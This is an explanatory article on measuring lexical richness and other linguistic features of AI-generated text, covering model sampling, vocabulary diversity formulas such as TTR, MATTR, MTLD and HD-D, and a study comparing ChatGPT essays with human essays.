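# Lexical Richness and Other Linguistic Features of AI-Generated Text

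## Language models, their text and the features that can be measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them to draft essays, news copy, emails and scientific papers. Linguists and computer scientists study this text much as they study human writing. They count how many different words it contains, look for words and constructions that are more common than in human prose, and compare it with what people write in the same situation. Much of this work concerns lexical richness, the overall quality of a text's vocabulary. Other studies cover grammar, style and the sounds of words.

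### How a model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In their example, a model given the string "so long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program picks a word at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the string and computes new probabilities for the word after that. This random choice, called sampling, is why the same question can produce two differently worded answers.

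The probabilities start out as raw scores. The network computes a score u for each item in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(w) = exp(u(w)/τ) / Σ exp(u(v)/τ)

The sum runs over every item v in the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which the user or developer can change. In a toy vocabulary of four words, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 give the probabilities above when τ is 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 and that of "that" falls to 0.02. At 10, the four probabilities are almost equal, ranging from 0.23 to 0.27. Always taking the most probable word produces generic and often repetitive text, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, while plain sampling produces too many odd words, because each unlikely word is rarely chosen but there are very many of them. The variety of a text's vocabulary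 therefore depends partly on the temperature chosen.

Strictly speaking, models work with model tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. In English, most model tokens correspond roughly to words. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words but 27 model tokens, three of them for "Energieinhalt" ("energy content"). Because a model can freely recombine fragments, it can produce words that never occurred in its training text. Researchers therefore have to estimate the size of its working vocabulary from the text it produces, not from its list of model tokens.

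Linguists used "token" in their own sense long before it meant a language model's unit of text. The sentence "The dog had slept by the door, then slowly crossed the yard" has 12 word tokens, one for each occurrence of a word, but only 10 word types, or distinct words, because "the" appears three times. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) prefer "word instance" for an occurrence, to reserve "token" for the model's unit. Studies of vocabulary generally keep the terms "token" and "type".

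### What training does to the probabilities

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, and so changes which words come out as probable. Developers do this in stages.

In pretraining, which produces a base model, developers run billions of tokens of existing text, mostly from the web, through the network. At each position the network predicts the next token, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "all", the penalty is about 0.82 for a model that gave it a probability of 0.44 and about 2.53 for one that gave it 0.08. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows each context in real text. Pretraining therefore moves the model's vocabulary towards that of its sources.

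A base model does little more than continue text. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early OpenAI GPT model that was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and instead produced an English sentence about a small dog crossing the road. Developers address this with instruction tuning. They continue the same next-token training on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses, scoring only the model's predictions of the responses. The style of these responses then also influences the model's word choice, although they contain far less text than the base model's training data.

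The next stage is preference training. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and an algorithm then raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). The data seem to help as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one, even if it is not good in itself. In one dataset, for example, the preferred reply to a question about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie is false. Preference training shifts the target from typical text, which the base model was trained to produce, to text that raters like, and word frequencies can drift away from those of ordinary writing as a result.

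Many current models are further trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, which rewards them for correct answers. Researchers usually use "instruction-tuned" for any model trained in these ways after pretraining. Chatbots are instruction-tuned, so most findings about "AI text" are about instruction-tuned models and may not hold for the base models they were built from.

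### Lexical richness and its parts

Researchers who study language learning use lexical richness to assess a learner's command of vocabulary. They commonly divide it into density, diversity and sophistication. The linguist Xiaofei Lu used this division in 2012, and *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) applies it to scientific writing.

Lexical density is the share of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) among all the words of a text. The rest are function words, such as "the", "by" and "and". Academic prose is denser than speech. The figure also depends on which words are counted as content words. Counting all verbs and adverbs, the sentence about the dog has eight content words out of 12, a density of 0.67. *Analyzing Effect of Repeated Reading on Oral Fluency and Narrative Production* (2020), a study of second-language learners, excludes auxiliary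 verbs and counts only adverbs formed from adjectives. This excludes "had" and "then" but keeps "slowly", which lowers the sentence's density to 0.50.

Lexical diversity is how varied the words are, as opposed to repeated. Ten types in 12 tokens is high, but any short text scores high, and the formulas that correct for length need a discussion of their own. Repetition is also only one aspect of the matter. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, work with a scheme of seven dimensions that affect how varied a text seems to human judges:

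- volume, the length of the text
- abundance, the number of distinct words
- variety-repetition, the proportion of distinct to repeated words
- evenness, how equally the text spreads its occurrences over its words
- dispersion, the distance between repetitions of a word
- disparity, how much the words differ from one another
- specialness, the presence of particular words that stand out

Lexical sophistication is the share of advanced or uncommon words. Replacing "crossed" with "traversed" in the sentence about the dog raises its sophistication but leaves its density and diversity unchanged. A shopping list of everyday foods has high density and diversity but low sophistication, because nearly every word is a content word, hardly any word repeats, and none of them is rare.

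Authors do not always use these terms in the same way. In *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, a survey of 44 studies, Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025) found a "density" score whose formula resembles the usual measures of diversity. The name of a measure is therefore a poor guide unless the reader also knows how it was computed.

### Sound, word form, grammar and register

Vocabulary is one level at which linguists describe language. The others that matter for model text are these:

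| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (phonology) | The consonants, vowels and rhythm of words | Many people match the invented word "kiki" to a spiky shape |
| Word form (morphology) | The meaningful parts inside a word | "Announce" plus "-ment" makes "announcement" |
| Grammar (syntax) | The arrangement of words in a sentence | "She announced this" puts the object last; "this she announced" puts it first |
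| Register | The variety of language tied to a situation | "Can't make it, sorry" in a text message; "I regret that I am unable to attend" in a formal letter |

The levels overlap in practice. The ending of "announcement" is a matter of word form, but a page full of such nouns also reads as formal, which is a matter of register. *Differentiating Between Human-Written and AI-Generated Texts Using Automatically Extracted Linguistic Features* (2024) found that AI texts had higher lexical density and more difficult words, while human essays had more pronouns and auxiliary verbs. It interprets these differences as a matter of register, with the AI texts leaning towards academic writing and the human essays towards conversation. On that reading, the higher lexical density reflects formality more than a richer vocabulary.

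*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) defines a model's language as human-like if its linguistic features follow the same distribution as those of human texts in the same register. The method compares a human corpus and a model corpus from one register. It extracts 67 features from each, following a list that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988, and computes a statistical distance between the two sets. A model could therefore come close to human news reports and still be far from human conversation.

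### Features of text and judgements about words

Research on how language models use language includes both measurements of the text they generate and studies of their judgements about words. A researcher can measure features of text by asking a model for five hundred essays and counting the words in them. To study judgements, a researcher can give the model a single word or an invented string and ask whether it is a real word, how common it is, or whether it suggests something sharp or something round. *Beware of Words* (Martínez, Hernández and colleagues, 2024) mentions both kinds of work together when it lists earlier research, but Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey covers only generated text and leaves the question of how far models are aware of linguistic constraints to other reviews.

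It is safer to keep features counted in a model's text separate from the model's judgements about language, because the two may disagree. People recognise many words that they never write, and a model may likewise correctly label "lugubrious" as a rare adjective when asked, yet never use it in its essays. The two kinds of evidence also have different sources of error. Counts depend on the prompt and the sampling settings, whereas judgements depend on how the researcher phrased the question and which options were offered. Most studies of vocabulary and grammar count features of text, while most studies of sound, including the experiments on whether models rely more on consonants than on vowels to identify a word, collect judgements.

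### Why researchers began to measure this

Developers compare models mainly by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A widely used one, MMLU, has 15,908 questions in 57 areas, from medicine to law, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Martínez and colleagues objected in 2024 that such scores don't measure how a model uses language. Two models with the same score could write with very different vocabularies.

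They cared about the gap because they expected novels and textbooks written by or with the help of models to become common. People pick up words from what they read, and developers may train later models on the same texts. On this argument, a word that models do not use will become less frequent and may eventually fall out of use among both people and models.

This forecast holds only if models write a large share of what people read, their word choices differ consistently from human ones, and readers pick those choices up. The experiments in *Beware of Words*, which varied ChatGPT's version, settings and assigned role, cover only how the model uses words. Evidence on the other conditions has to come from published writing and from studies with people.

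Other researchers had more immediate motives. Corpus linguists draw conclusions about a language from large collections of human text, and Terčon and Dobrovoljc point out that they can no longer assume the text is authentic. Another motive is detection. Kendro and colleagues note that human judges, including trained applied linguists, have repeatedly failed to tell model text from human text, while detailed linguistic measurement does better. This is a reason to count features, since systematic differences can exist without readers noticing them.

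### Why each finding needs a model and a date

Terčon and Dobrovoljc surveyed 44 studies, 25 of which used GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that was easiest to access when most of the researchers were collecting texts. Only 15 studies used models from more than one family, and only nine tried more than one type of prompt. Forty dealt with English. Terčon and Dobrovoljc warn that most of the findings may apply primarily to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced with several generations of newer models.

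The warning matters most for the best-known result, that AI text is less lexically diverse than human text. Almost all the surveyed studies reported this, but one of them, by Herbold and colleagues in 2023, found human writing more diverse than the output of GPT-3.5 and less diverse than that of GPT-4. Kendro and colleagues later compared essays from four ChatGPT models with essays by 240 people on the same question. As a group, the model essays were more diverse on all six dimensions measured, and the two newest models differed most from the human writers. The early finding therefore does not hold for the newer models on that essay question.

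Some regularities hold across models. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, tested 284 features on the output of 30 models in 10 kinds of text. Many of the indicators proposed in earlier work depended heavily on context, but measures of lexical richness remained useful for telling human from machine text across model families. The values of these measures can still differ considerably between models, so figures from a study of GPT-3.5 can't be assumed to hold for other models.

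A product name may not be enough to identify a model, because a company can change the model behind it. Martínez and colleagues recorded the exact versions they used, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-4-1106-preview. One study in the survey gives only the name "ChatGPT", which Terčon and Dobrovoljc assumed meant GPT-3.5, and another does not specify its model.

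## How vocabulary diversity is calculated

The simplest measure of lexical diversity is the type-token ratio (TTR), the number of word types V divided by the number of word tokens N:

TTR = V / N

"The cat sat on the mat and the dog slept" has 10 word tokens and 8 types, since "the" occurs three times, so its TTR is 0.8. Repeating the sentence gives 20 tokens but still 8 types, and the TTR falls to 0.4. TTR also falls as ordinary prose gets longer, though more gradually, because writers keep reusing the words of their topic and common words like "the", "of" and "is". A whole essay therefore nearly always has a lower TTR than its first paragraph.

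This makes the plain TTR unsuitable for most comparisons of people with chatbots, because chatbots often write more. In the essay experiment by Kendro and colleagues, the human groups averaged 266 to 287 words and the four ChatGPT models averaged 350 to 543. Bestgen notes in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* (2024) that linguists have been trying to remove the effect of length for more than a century. Their solutions either adjust the ratio with a formula or measure samples of the same size from every text.

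### The laws of Zipf and Heaps

Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, explains why new words become scarcer. If f(r) is the frequency of the r-th most common word in a large text, then roughly

f(r) = C / r^s

where C is a constant and s is close to 1. The second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. A few words therefore take up much of the text, while a great many occur only once or twice. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the frequencies form a nearly straight line with a slope of −s.

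Heaps's law describes how the vocabulary grows with the text:

V = k N^β

Here k and β are constants for a given body of text, and β lies between 0 and 1. If k is 20 and β is 0.5, a text of 10,000 words has 2,000 types and one of 40,000 words has 4,000. The TTR drops from 0.2 to 0.1 only because the text is longer. The two laws are connected because a longer tail of rare words in Zipf's distribution means that new words keep appearing for longer.

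A flatter Zipf line than that of comparable human prose means that a text uses its words more evenly, while a steeper line means that it relies more on the most common words. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), a study of search systems that match words, found smoother slopes in the core vocabulary of model text. It interprets them as a sign that model text favours the listener in what Zipf described as a conflict between speaker and listener. Speakers save effort by using a few words for many meanings, while listeners benefit from a separate word for each meaning. The slope alone can't establish this interpretation, because topic and formality also affect how often each word occurs.

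A departure from Heaps's law is easier to interpret, because a lower β or k than in human text means that each additional page adds fewer new words. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), which examines how model-written training data affects later models, fitted such curves and found that vocabulary grew much faster in human text than in the output of any model it used. A narrow range of topics would also flatten the curve, so the comparison is most informative when people and models respond to the same prompts.

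### Root TTR and Maas

Root TTR, also known as Guiraud's R, divides by the square root of the length:

Root TTR = V / √N

This cancels the effect of length only if β in Heaps's law is exactly 0.5. If β is 0.6, quadrupling the length of a text raises its root TTR by about 15%. The Maas index uses logarithms instead:

Maas = (log N − log V) / (log N)²

It fits a growth curve that bends downwards on logarithmic scales, and lower values mean more diversity.

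For example, Martínez and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 write 126 essays on topics from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and treated the essays as one text of 52,778 words with 4,551 distinct words. The plain TTR is 0.086. Dividing 4,551 by the square root of 52,778, which is 229.7, gives a root TTR of 19.8. With natural logarithms, log N is 10.87 and log V is 8.42, so the Maas value is 2.45 / 118.2, or about 0.02. With base-10 logarithms it would be 0.048, so two Maas values are comparable only if they were calculated with the same base. The documentation of *textstat lexdiv*, a function in the R programming language, lists a related measure by Maas in two versions that differ only in the base of the logarithm.

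The value of 19.8 describes the whole collection, not a typical essay. The essays average 419 words, and an essay of that length would need about 405 distinct words to score 19.8.

### Measures that use samples of a fixed length

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) takes the TTR of the first n words, moves the window forward by one word, takes the TTR again and continues to the end of the text. The score is the average over all N − n + 1 windows:

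MATTR = Σ V(i) / [n × (N − n + 1)]

V(i) is the number of types in the i-th window, and n is usually 50 in research on language learning. Kendro and colleagues report the average number of types per window without dividing by n, so their figure of 38.4 for one group of writers corresponds to a MATTR of 0.77.

If the window is 10 words long, the sentence about the cat has a MATTR of 0.8 whether it appears once or twice, because every window contains the same 10 words, though not always in the same order. The score no longer depends on length, but it also doesn't fall when half of the text is a copy, because MATTR only measures repetition within each window.

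In *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, Bestgen (2025) also points out a less obvious flaw in MATTR, which is that a word's effect on the score depends on its position. The first word of a text falls into only one window, while a word in the middle falls into n windows, where n is the window length in words. Using a three-word window on an artificial text of five words, four of them identical, Bestgen obtained a MATTR of 0.44 when the different word came first and 0.67 when it was in the middle. This could matter for essays with formulaic endings, since MATTR gives less weight to the last 49 words when the window is 50 words long.

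The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) fixes the ratio and lets the length vary. The program reads from the first word and recalculates the TTR after each one. When the TTR falls below a threshold, usually 0.72, the program counts one factor and starts afresh with the next word. Bestgen's description also sets a minimum of 10 words for a segment. The leftover words at the end count as part of a factor, in proportion to how far their TTR has fallen from 1 towards 0.72:

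partial factor = (1 − TTR of the leftover words) / (1 − 0.72)

The program divides the number of words by the number of factors to get the average length of a stretch that stays above the threshold. It then repeats the procedure from the last word to the first and averages the two results.

In the doubled sentence, the TTR is 0.73 after 11 words and 0.67 after 12, so the first factor ends at the second "cat". The remaining eight words have seven types, which gives a TTR of 0.875 and a partial factor of 0.45. Dividing the 20 words by 1.45 factors gives 13.8. When the text is read backwards, the leftover words have only six types, and the result is 10.6. The MTLD is the average of the two results, 12.2. A text this short is useful only as an illustration, but it shows how strongly the leftover words can influence the score. In longer texts, they matter most when diversity is high, because there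 are few complete factors.

HD-D, short for hypergeometric distribution D, works with random samples. It is the average TTR of all possible samples of n words from the text, usually with n set to 42. The program doesn't have to draw these samples, because probability theory gives the exact answer:

HD-D = (1/n) × Σ [1 − C(N − f, n) / C(N, n)]

The sum runs over all types, f is the number of times a type occurs, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that a sample contains none of a word's occurrences. If n is 10, a word that occurs twice in the doubled sentence has a 76% chance of appearing in a sample, and "the", with six occurrences, has a chance of more than 99%. A sample therefore contains 6.3 types on average, which gives an HD-D of 0.63, compared with 0.8 for the single sentence. Copying the sentence lowers the score because HD-D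 counts repetitions at any distance. Word order has no effect, so five occurrences of a word contribute the same amount whether they are in one sentence or spread over several pages.

Yule's K, which the statistician Udny Yule published in 1944, is based on the same idea with samples of two:

K = 10,000 × (Σ f² − N) / N²

K is roughly 10,000 times the probability that two words drawn at random from the text are the same, so a higher K means less diversity. A word that occurs once adds nothing to K, because f² and f are then equal. A word that makes up 6% of a long text adds about 36 points. K therefore mostly reflects how often a writer uses the most common words.

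The table gives the values for the sentence written once and written twice. MATTR and HD-D use n = 10, and Maas uses natural logarithms.

| Measure | Once | Twice | More diversity means | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTR | 0.80 | 0.40 | Higher | Cannot separate repetition from length |
| Root TTR | 2.53 | 1.79 | Higher | Removes length only if β is 0.5 |
| Maas | 0.042 | 0.102 | Lower | Removes length only for one shape of growth curve |
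| MATTR | 0.80 | 0.80 | Higher | Repetition beyond the window |
| MTLD | 14.0 | 12.2 | Higher | Repetition between factors |
| HD-D | 0.80 | 0.63 | Higher | Distance between repetitions |
| Yule's K | 600 | 1,100 | Lower | Rare words |

None of these formulas takes account of which words a writer chose. Replacing "cat" with "ocelot" would leave every value in the table unchanged.

### Jarvis's dimensions

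All of these measures compare distinct words with repeated ones, which is only one of the seven dimensions in the scheme of Scott Jarvis, an applied linguist and co-author of the ChatGPT essay study. As early as 1935, Zipf described diversity partly in terms of word frequencies and the intervals between repetitions. Kendro and colleagues turn six of the seven dimensions into numbers:

| Dimension | How they compute it |
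|---|---|
| Volume | Number of word tokens |
| Abundance | Number of types, with all inflections of a word counted as one |
| Variety-repetition | MATTR with a window of 50 words |
| Evenness | An index derived from Shannon's measure of diversity |
| Disparity | Average number of words in the text that share a meaning, according to the dictionary database WordNet |
| Dispersion | Relative number of times that a word recurs within 20 words; lower values mean more diversity |
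| Specialness | Not measured |

Shannon's measure is H = −Σ p × log p, where p is each word's share of the text. A common evenness index divides H by its largest possible value, log V, so a text in which every word is equally frequent scores 1. The sentence about the cat scores 0.95, whether it appears once or twice. In essays of a few hundred words, most words occur only once or twice, which pushes all scores towards 1. The group averages in the ChatGPT study lie between 0.97 and 0.99.

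The disparity score is harder to interpret. Disparity means the degree of difference between the words of a text, yet the score rises when more words share a meaning, as "big" and "large" do. Kendro and colleagues count the models' slightly higher score, 1.04 against 1.03, as greater diversity, but one could equally argue that a text full of near-synonyms has less disparity. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* also uses WordNet and treats larger groups of synonyms as a sign of diversity. Both results show that models use more synonyms, but whether this makes a text more varied depends on whether variety refers to wording or meaning.

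Volume and abundance grow with the length of a text, so a model can score higher on them by writing more. Kendro and colleagues therefore left them out when they trained a program to tell essays written by people from those written by models.

### Variety within a text and across texts

If ten essays have 100 words each, 70 of them distinct, every essay has a TTR of 0.7. The TTR of the whole set is 0.07 if all ten essays use the same 70 distinct words, and 0.7 if no two essays share a word, because the set then has 700 distinct words. Real essays always share words such as "the", so the TTR of a real set falls between these extremes, but it can't be calculated from the TTRs of the individual essays.

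A model can therefore vary its words well within each answer and still use much the same words in every answer. A teacher reading thirty of its essays might notice this repetition, but someone reading only one would not. Within-text diversity is useful for assessing the style of a single text, while the concern that words will fall out of use is about across-text diversity.

Martínez and colleagues computed root TTR and Maas on all the answers in a category combined, but computed MATTR and MTLD on each answer separately and then averaged the scores. If they had merged the answers for MATTR and MTLD, some MATTR windows and MTLD factors would have started in one answer and ended in another. This difference in method explains how an instruction to write like an erudite person could raise the root TTR and Maas scores but barely change the MATTR and MTLD scores.

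The phonemic fluency task, in which people list words that begin with a given letter, clearly separates diversity within a text from diversity across texts. A good list contains no repeats, so its type-token ratio (TTR) is 1, and nearly all the variation is between lists. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) pooled the lists of many human participants and, separately, those of many simulated ones. The most varied model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226 distinct words, fewer than half the human number.

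The distinction may also reconcile two findings that appear to conflict. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* found a higher TTR in individual model documents than in human ones in all its datasets, while *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* found that vocabulary grew more slowly over whole collections of model text. The findings are compatible, but because the two papers used different texts, they do not show that a single model produces both patterns.

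*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of across-text diversity: across-input diversity, the variety of answers to many different prompts, and per-input diversity, the variety of answers to one prompt asked repeatedly. Different prompts introduce different topics, each with its own vocabulary, so a model could score well on across-input diversity and still give almost the same answer each time someone repeats a prompt.

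### Word forms, topic and sample size

The count of types depends on what a researcher treats as one word. "Walk", "walks" and "walked" are three types as written, but one after lemmatisation, which reduces each form to its dictionary entry. Kendro and colleagues lemmatised the essays they studied, whereas Bestgen counted "be", "is" and "were" as separate types. Lemmatisation lowers the scores, so values from the two studies are not directly comparable. The choice may not affect conclusions much in English. Martínez and colleagues found similar trends in ChatGPT's output after reducing words to lemmas, and also after removing the most common words. Lemmatisation matters more in languages whose words take many endings. Treffers-Daller, in *Measuring lexical diversity among L2 learners of French*, tested several measures on stories told by 41 learners and 23 native speakers and stressed the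 need for careful lemmatisation.

Topic also affects vocabulary diversity. A conversation about a single school subject needs fewer different words than one about a whole day. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) compared recorded conversations with model-generated ones. Among the recorded conversations, classroom talk had the lowest TTR, which the study attributes to its narrow range of themes. Texts from a model given one essay question would therefore differ in diversity from texts by people who chose their own subjects, even if the model and the people used language in the same way.

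Sample size affects a collection of texts in the same way that length affects a single text. The study of child-adult conversations drew ten random samples of 20,000 tokens from each collection and averaged their TTRs. Guo and colleagues drew 40,000 samples for each of their counts. Both methods make figures comparable within a study, but not between studies. If β is 0.5, doubling the sample from 20,000 to 40,000 words lowers the TTR by 29%.

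Samples of equal length must also be representative of the texts they come from. In 2018, Treffers-Daller and colleagues recommended counting the types in a fixed-length section from the middle of each text. *Back to basics in measuring lexical diversity* (2024) argues that this is, in the words of its subtitle, "too simple to be true". The method discards everything outside that section, including introductions and conclusions, where a chatbot's stock phrases might well be concentrated.

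A high diversity score does not guarantee good writing. Guo and colleagues point out that a model with random, untrained weights could produce very diverse but worthless text. The formulas count an invented or misspelled word as a new type, so researchers have to check that a text makes sense before they measure it.

### Tests of the measures

A measure unaffected by text length should give a text and a shorter sample of it about the same score. In 2010 McCarthy and Jarvis compared MTLD with TTR, Maas, Yule's K, HD-D and an older measure that approximates HD-D. They found that only MTLD did not vary with length. They also found that MTLD, HD-D and Maas each captured something the others did not, and advised researchers to use all three.

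Bestgen disagrees with part of this, mainly because of how researchers usually carry out such tests. In the most common method, they cut a text into halves, thirds and quarters, and compare the average score of the pieces with that of the whole. But cutting also removes repetitions. If a conclusion repeats the introduction, neither half contains the repetition, so HD-D changes for a reason unrelated to any fault in the formula. Bestgen prefers to divide the text into blocks of two, three or four words and randomly assign one word from each block to each sample, so that every sample covers the whole text in the original order.

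Bestgen also objects to the usual statistical test, which compares only the average scores at each length. When Bestgen cut 188 learner essays into pieces, the average MATTR stayed between 0.774 and 0.775, and the test showed no significant difference. But individual essays changed rank, so one could be less diverse than another at 60 words and more diverse at 120. When Bestgen shuffled the words randomly, each essay's score hardly changed, but the test showed a significant difference because the tiny changes all went in the same direction. Bestgen therefore used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between texts. A value of 1 means length has no effect.

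Across the 188 essays and another 223 longer ones, TTR, root TTR and Maas did very badly. MATTR and MTLD nearly always averaged above 0.90, and HD-D reached at least 0.999 in six of the eight comparisons. Bestgen concludes that researchers should avoid every measure that does not reduce texts to a common length, particularly root TTR, which is still popular. Martínez and colleagues used root TTR and Maas for their ChatGPT results, and took both to be independent of length. A difference between two settings could therefore come partly from the total number of words produced. Counting types in samples of equal size would avoid this problem.

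The better measures also have a weakness, because their results depend on the window, sample size or threshold that researchers choose. A 10-word window captures only immediate repetition, such as a speaker's stumbling, while a 200-word window also captures words that recur several paragraphs later. HD-D gives most weight to common words when the sample is small and more weight to rare words as the sample grows. Changing the setting can therefore reverse which of two texts scores as more diverse. Among the 188 essays, the correlation between MTLD and the quality ratings ranged from 0.24 at a threshold of 0.70 to 0.32 at 0.75. For most measures the differences were smaller, and Bestgen suspects that they rarely overturn a study's conclusions.

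Bestgen recommends HD-D for measuring the diversity of a whole text, and MATTR or MTLD for measuring local variety. Computing HD-D at several sample sizes shows whether a result depends on the sample size. Bestgen also suggests setting the sample size to the length of the shortest text, and there is a good case for doing so in studies of language models, where rare words are often the main concern.

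### Attempts at a standard for model output

These measures come from research on human writers, where the usual object of study is one essay. Developers of language models more often want to know how much boilerplate recurs over thousands of outputs. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared measures for this purpose and released a free software package called diversity. It took news summaries that six instruction-tuned models had written for 500 articles from each of two collections, and recommends four scores:

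- The compression ratio is the size of all the outputs in one file divided by the file's size after compression with the program gzip. Because gzip replaces repeated strings with short references, repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher ratio.
- The part-of-speech compression ratio applies the same method to grammatical labels such as "noun" and "verb", so it registers repeated sentence patterns even when the words differ.
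- Self-repetition measures how often sequences of four words from one output recur in the others.
- Self-BLEU treats each output as a reference text for the rest and measures how much their word sequences overlap.

The compression ratio correlated strongly with most of the older scores and is much faster to compute than scores that compare every pair of texts. Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with the rest, so the study recommends reporting it too. For summaries from one of the news collections, the part-of-speech ratio detected the most cases in which a model's text was less diverse than a human text despite being shorter, while MATTR detected none. MATTR's moving window can't detect a phrase that recurs many summaries later, so this result would be expected if the models repeat themselves mainly across texts.

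Length distorts these scores too. The news articles, written by journalists, averaged 452 words and had a compression ratio of 2.62, but their first three sentences alone had a ratio of 2.37. GPT-4's summaries averaged 55 words and had a ratio of 2.36, so comparing them with the full articles would make GPT-4 seem less repetitive than the journalists. The human-written reference summaries are a fairer comparison because they average 52 words, and their ratio was lower still, at 2.28. When the researchers cut all summaries to the length of the shortest, model text was less diverse than human text by both compression ratio and Self-BLEU.

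Guo and colleagues propose a broader benchmark, with separate scores for vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning on five tasks, from translation to story writing. For vocabulary, they divide the number of distinct words by the total number of words, do the same for two-word and three-word sequences, and average the three ratios. They chose this over a moving average to detect repetition across the whole set of outputs. Including sequences matters because a model that always writes "plays a crucial role" may use no fewer distinct words than a person but produces fewer distinct sequences.

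Neither proposal lets readers compare published scores freely. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* asks researchers to report text length with every score and says that scores from texts of different lengths cannot be meaningfully compared. Cutting all texts to the same length solves this within one study but is impractical for a public ranking. If a new model gave shorter answers, the organisers would have to recompute every earlier score, which they could do only if they still had the texts.

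## Comparing the vocabulary of models and people on the same task

Most early comparisons found that ChatGPT used a less varied vocabulary than people, while several newer ones have found the opposite. The findings conflict partly because of comparisons between texts on different subjects. Giving people and models the same task avoids this problem. In the most detailed experiment of this kind, the models used a more varied vocabulary than the people.

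### An essay question for 240 people and four models

Kendro and colleagues used a TOEFL question from 2006 and 2007 that asks whether it is better to have broad knowledge of many subjects than to specialise in one. They recruited 240 people through Prolific, an online pool of research participants, and asked each for an essay of at least 250 words. The participants formed eight groups of 30, divided by whether English was their first language and by their level of education (high school, bachelor's, master's or doctorate). Four ChatGPT models answered the same question 30 times each, with an added instruction to write an essay in prose. The researchers did not change the models' temperature.

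They then reduced every word to its dictionary form and calculated six measures of diversity. The table gives the averages. Higher values mean more diversity, except for dispersion, where lower values mean more diversity.

| Writer | Words | Distinct words | MATTR | Evenness | Disparity | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 273 | 131 | 38.49 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 16.39 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 468 | 213 | 41.28 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 8.65 |
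| ChatGPT-4 | 543 | 263 | 41.52 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 8.23 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 350 | 207 | 44.18 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 5.81 |
| ChatGPT-o4 mini | 501 | 313 | 44.97 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 4.81 |

The MATTR figures are counts of distinct words per 50-word window, not ratios. In a typical window from a human essay, 11 or 12 words were repeats, compared with about nine for ChatGPT-3.5 and five for o4 mini.

The models scored as more diverse on all six measures, and every difference was statistically significant. Whether a person or a model wrote the essay accounted for 61% of the variation in dispersion and 57% in MATTR, but only about 13% in disparity. The MATTR scores still overlapped, ranging from 33.2 to 43.5 for human essays and from 40.2 to 46.2 for model essays. The most varied human essay scored above the averages for ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 but below those for the two newer models.

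Neither education nor first language made a measurable difference to the human writers' MATTR. The averages for the eight groups were between 38.3 and 38.7, and people with doctorates scored about the same as people who had only finished high school.

Kendro and colleagues also trained support vector machines, programs that learn a boundary between groups, on the four measures that do not grow with text length. One program correctly labelled 70 of 72 new essays (97.2%) as human or model text, and dispersion contributed most to this result. Programs trained to predict the human writers' backgrounds were right 44.4% of the time for first language, where guessing would give 50%, and 25.9% of the time for education, where guessing would give 25%. Another program, which sorted essays into all 12 groups of writers, placed 23 of 27 model essays correctly but only one of 45 human essays.

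Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. For the tests on human writers, the paper lists sets of 172, 44 and 54 essays, which makes 270, but there were only 240. In the test with 12 groups, 24 correct answers out of 72 would be 33%, but the paper reports 29.2%. These discrepancies are too small to cast doubt on the difference between people and models.

### What the experiment can support

The models wrote between 1.3 and 2 times as much as the people did. Greater length normally lowers the TTR, so it hides part of the difference in scores and can't have caused the models' higher ones. Even so, the essays by o4 mini have a plain TTR of about 0.63, against 0.48 for the much shorter human essays, and ChatGPT-4 matches the human ratio in essays twice as long.

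The human essays are a weaker part of the experiment. Participants received a flat fee, so they gained nothing by taking longer, and many probably stopped soon after reaching 250 words, since the average was 273. Kendro and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have hurried, and cite earlier evidence that people who spend longer on a text may use a more diverse vocabulary. They also suggest that the question gave educated writers little opportunity to show what they knew. Either explanation could account for why the experiment found no effect of education when some other studies did. The experiment is good evidence about people doing a short paid task, but much weaker evidence about people who write with care or for a living.

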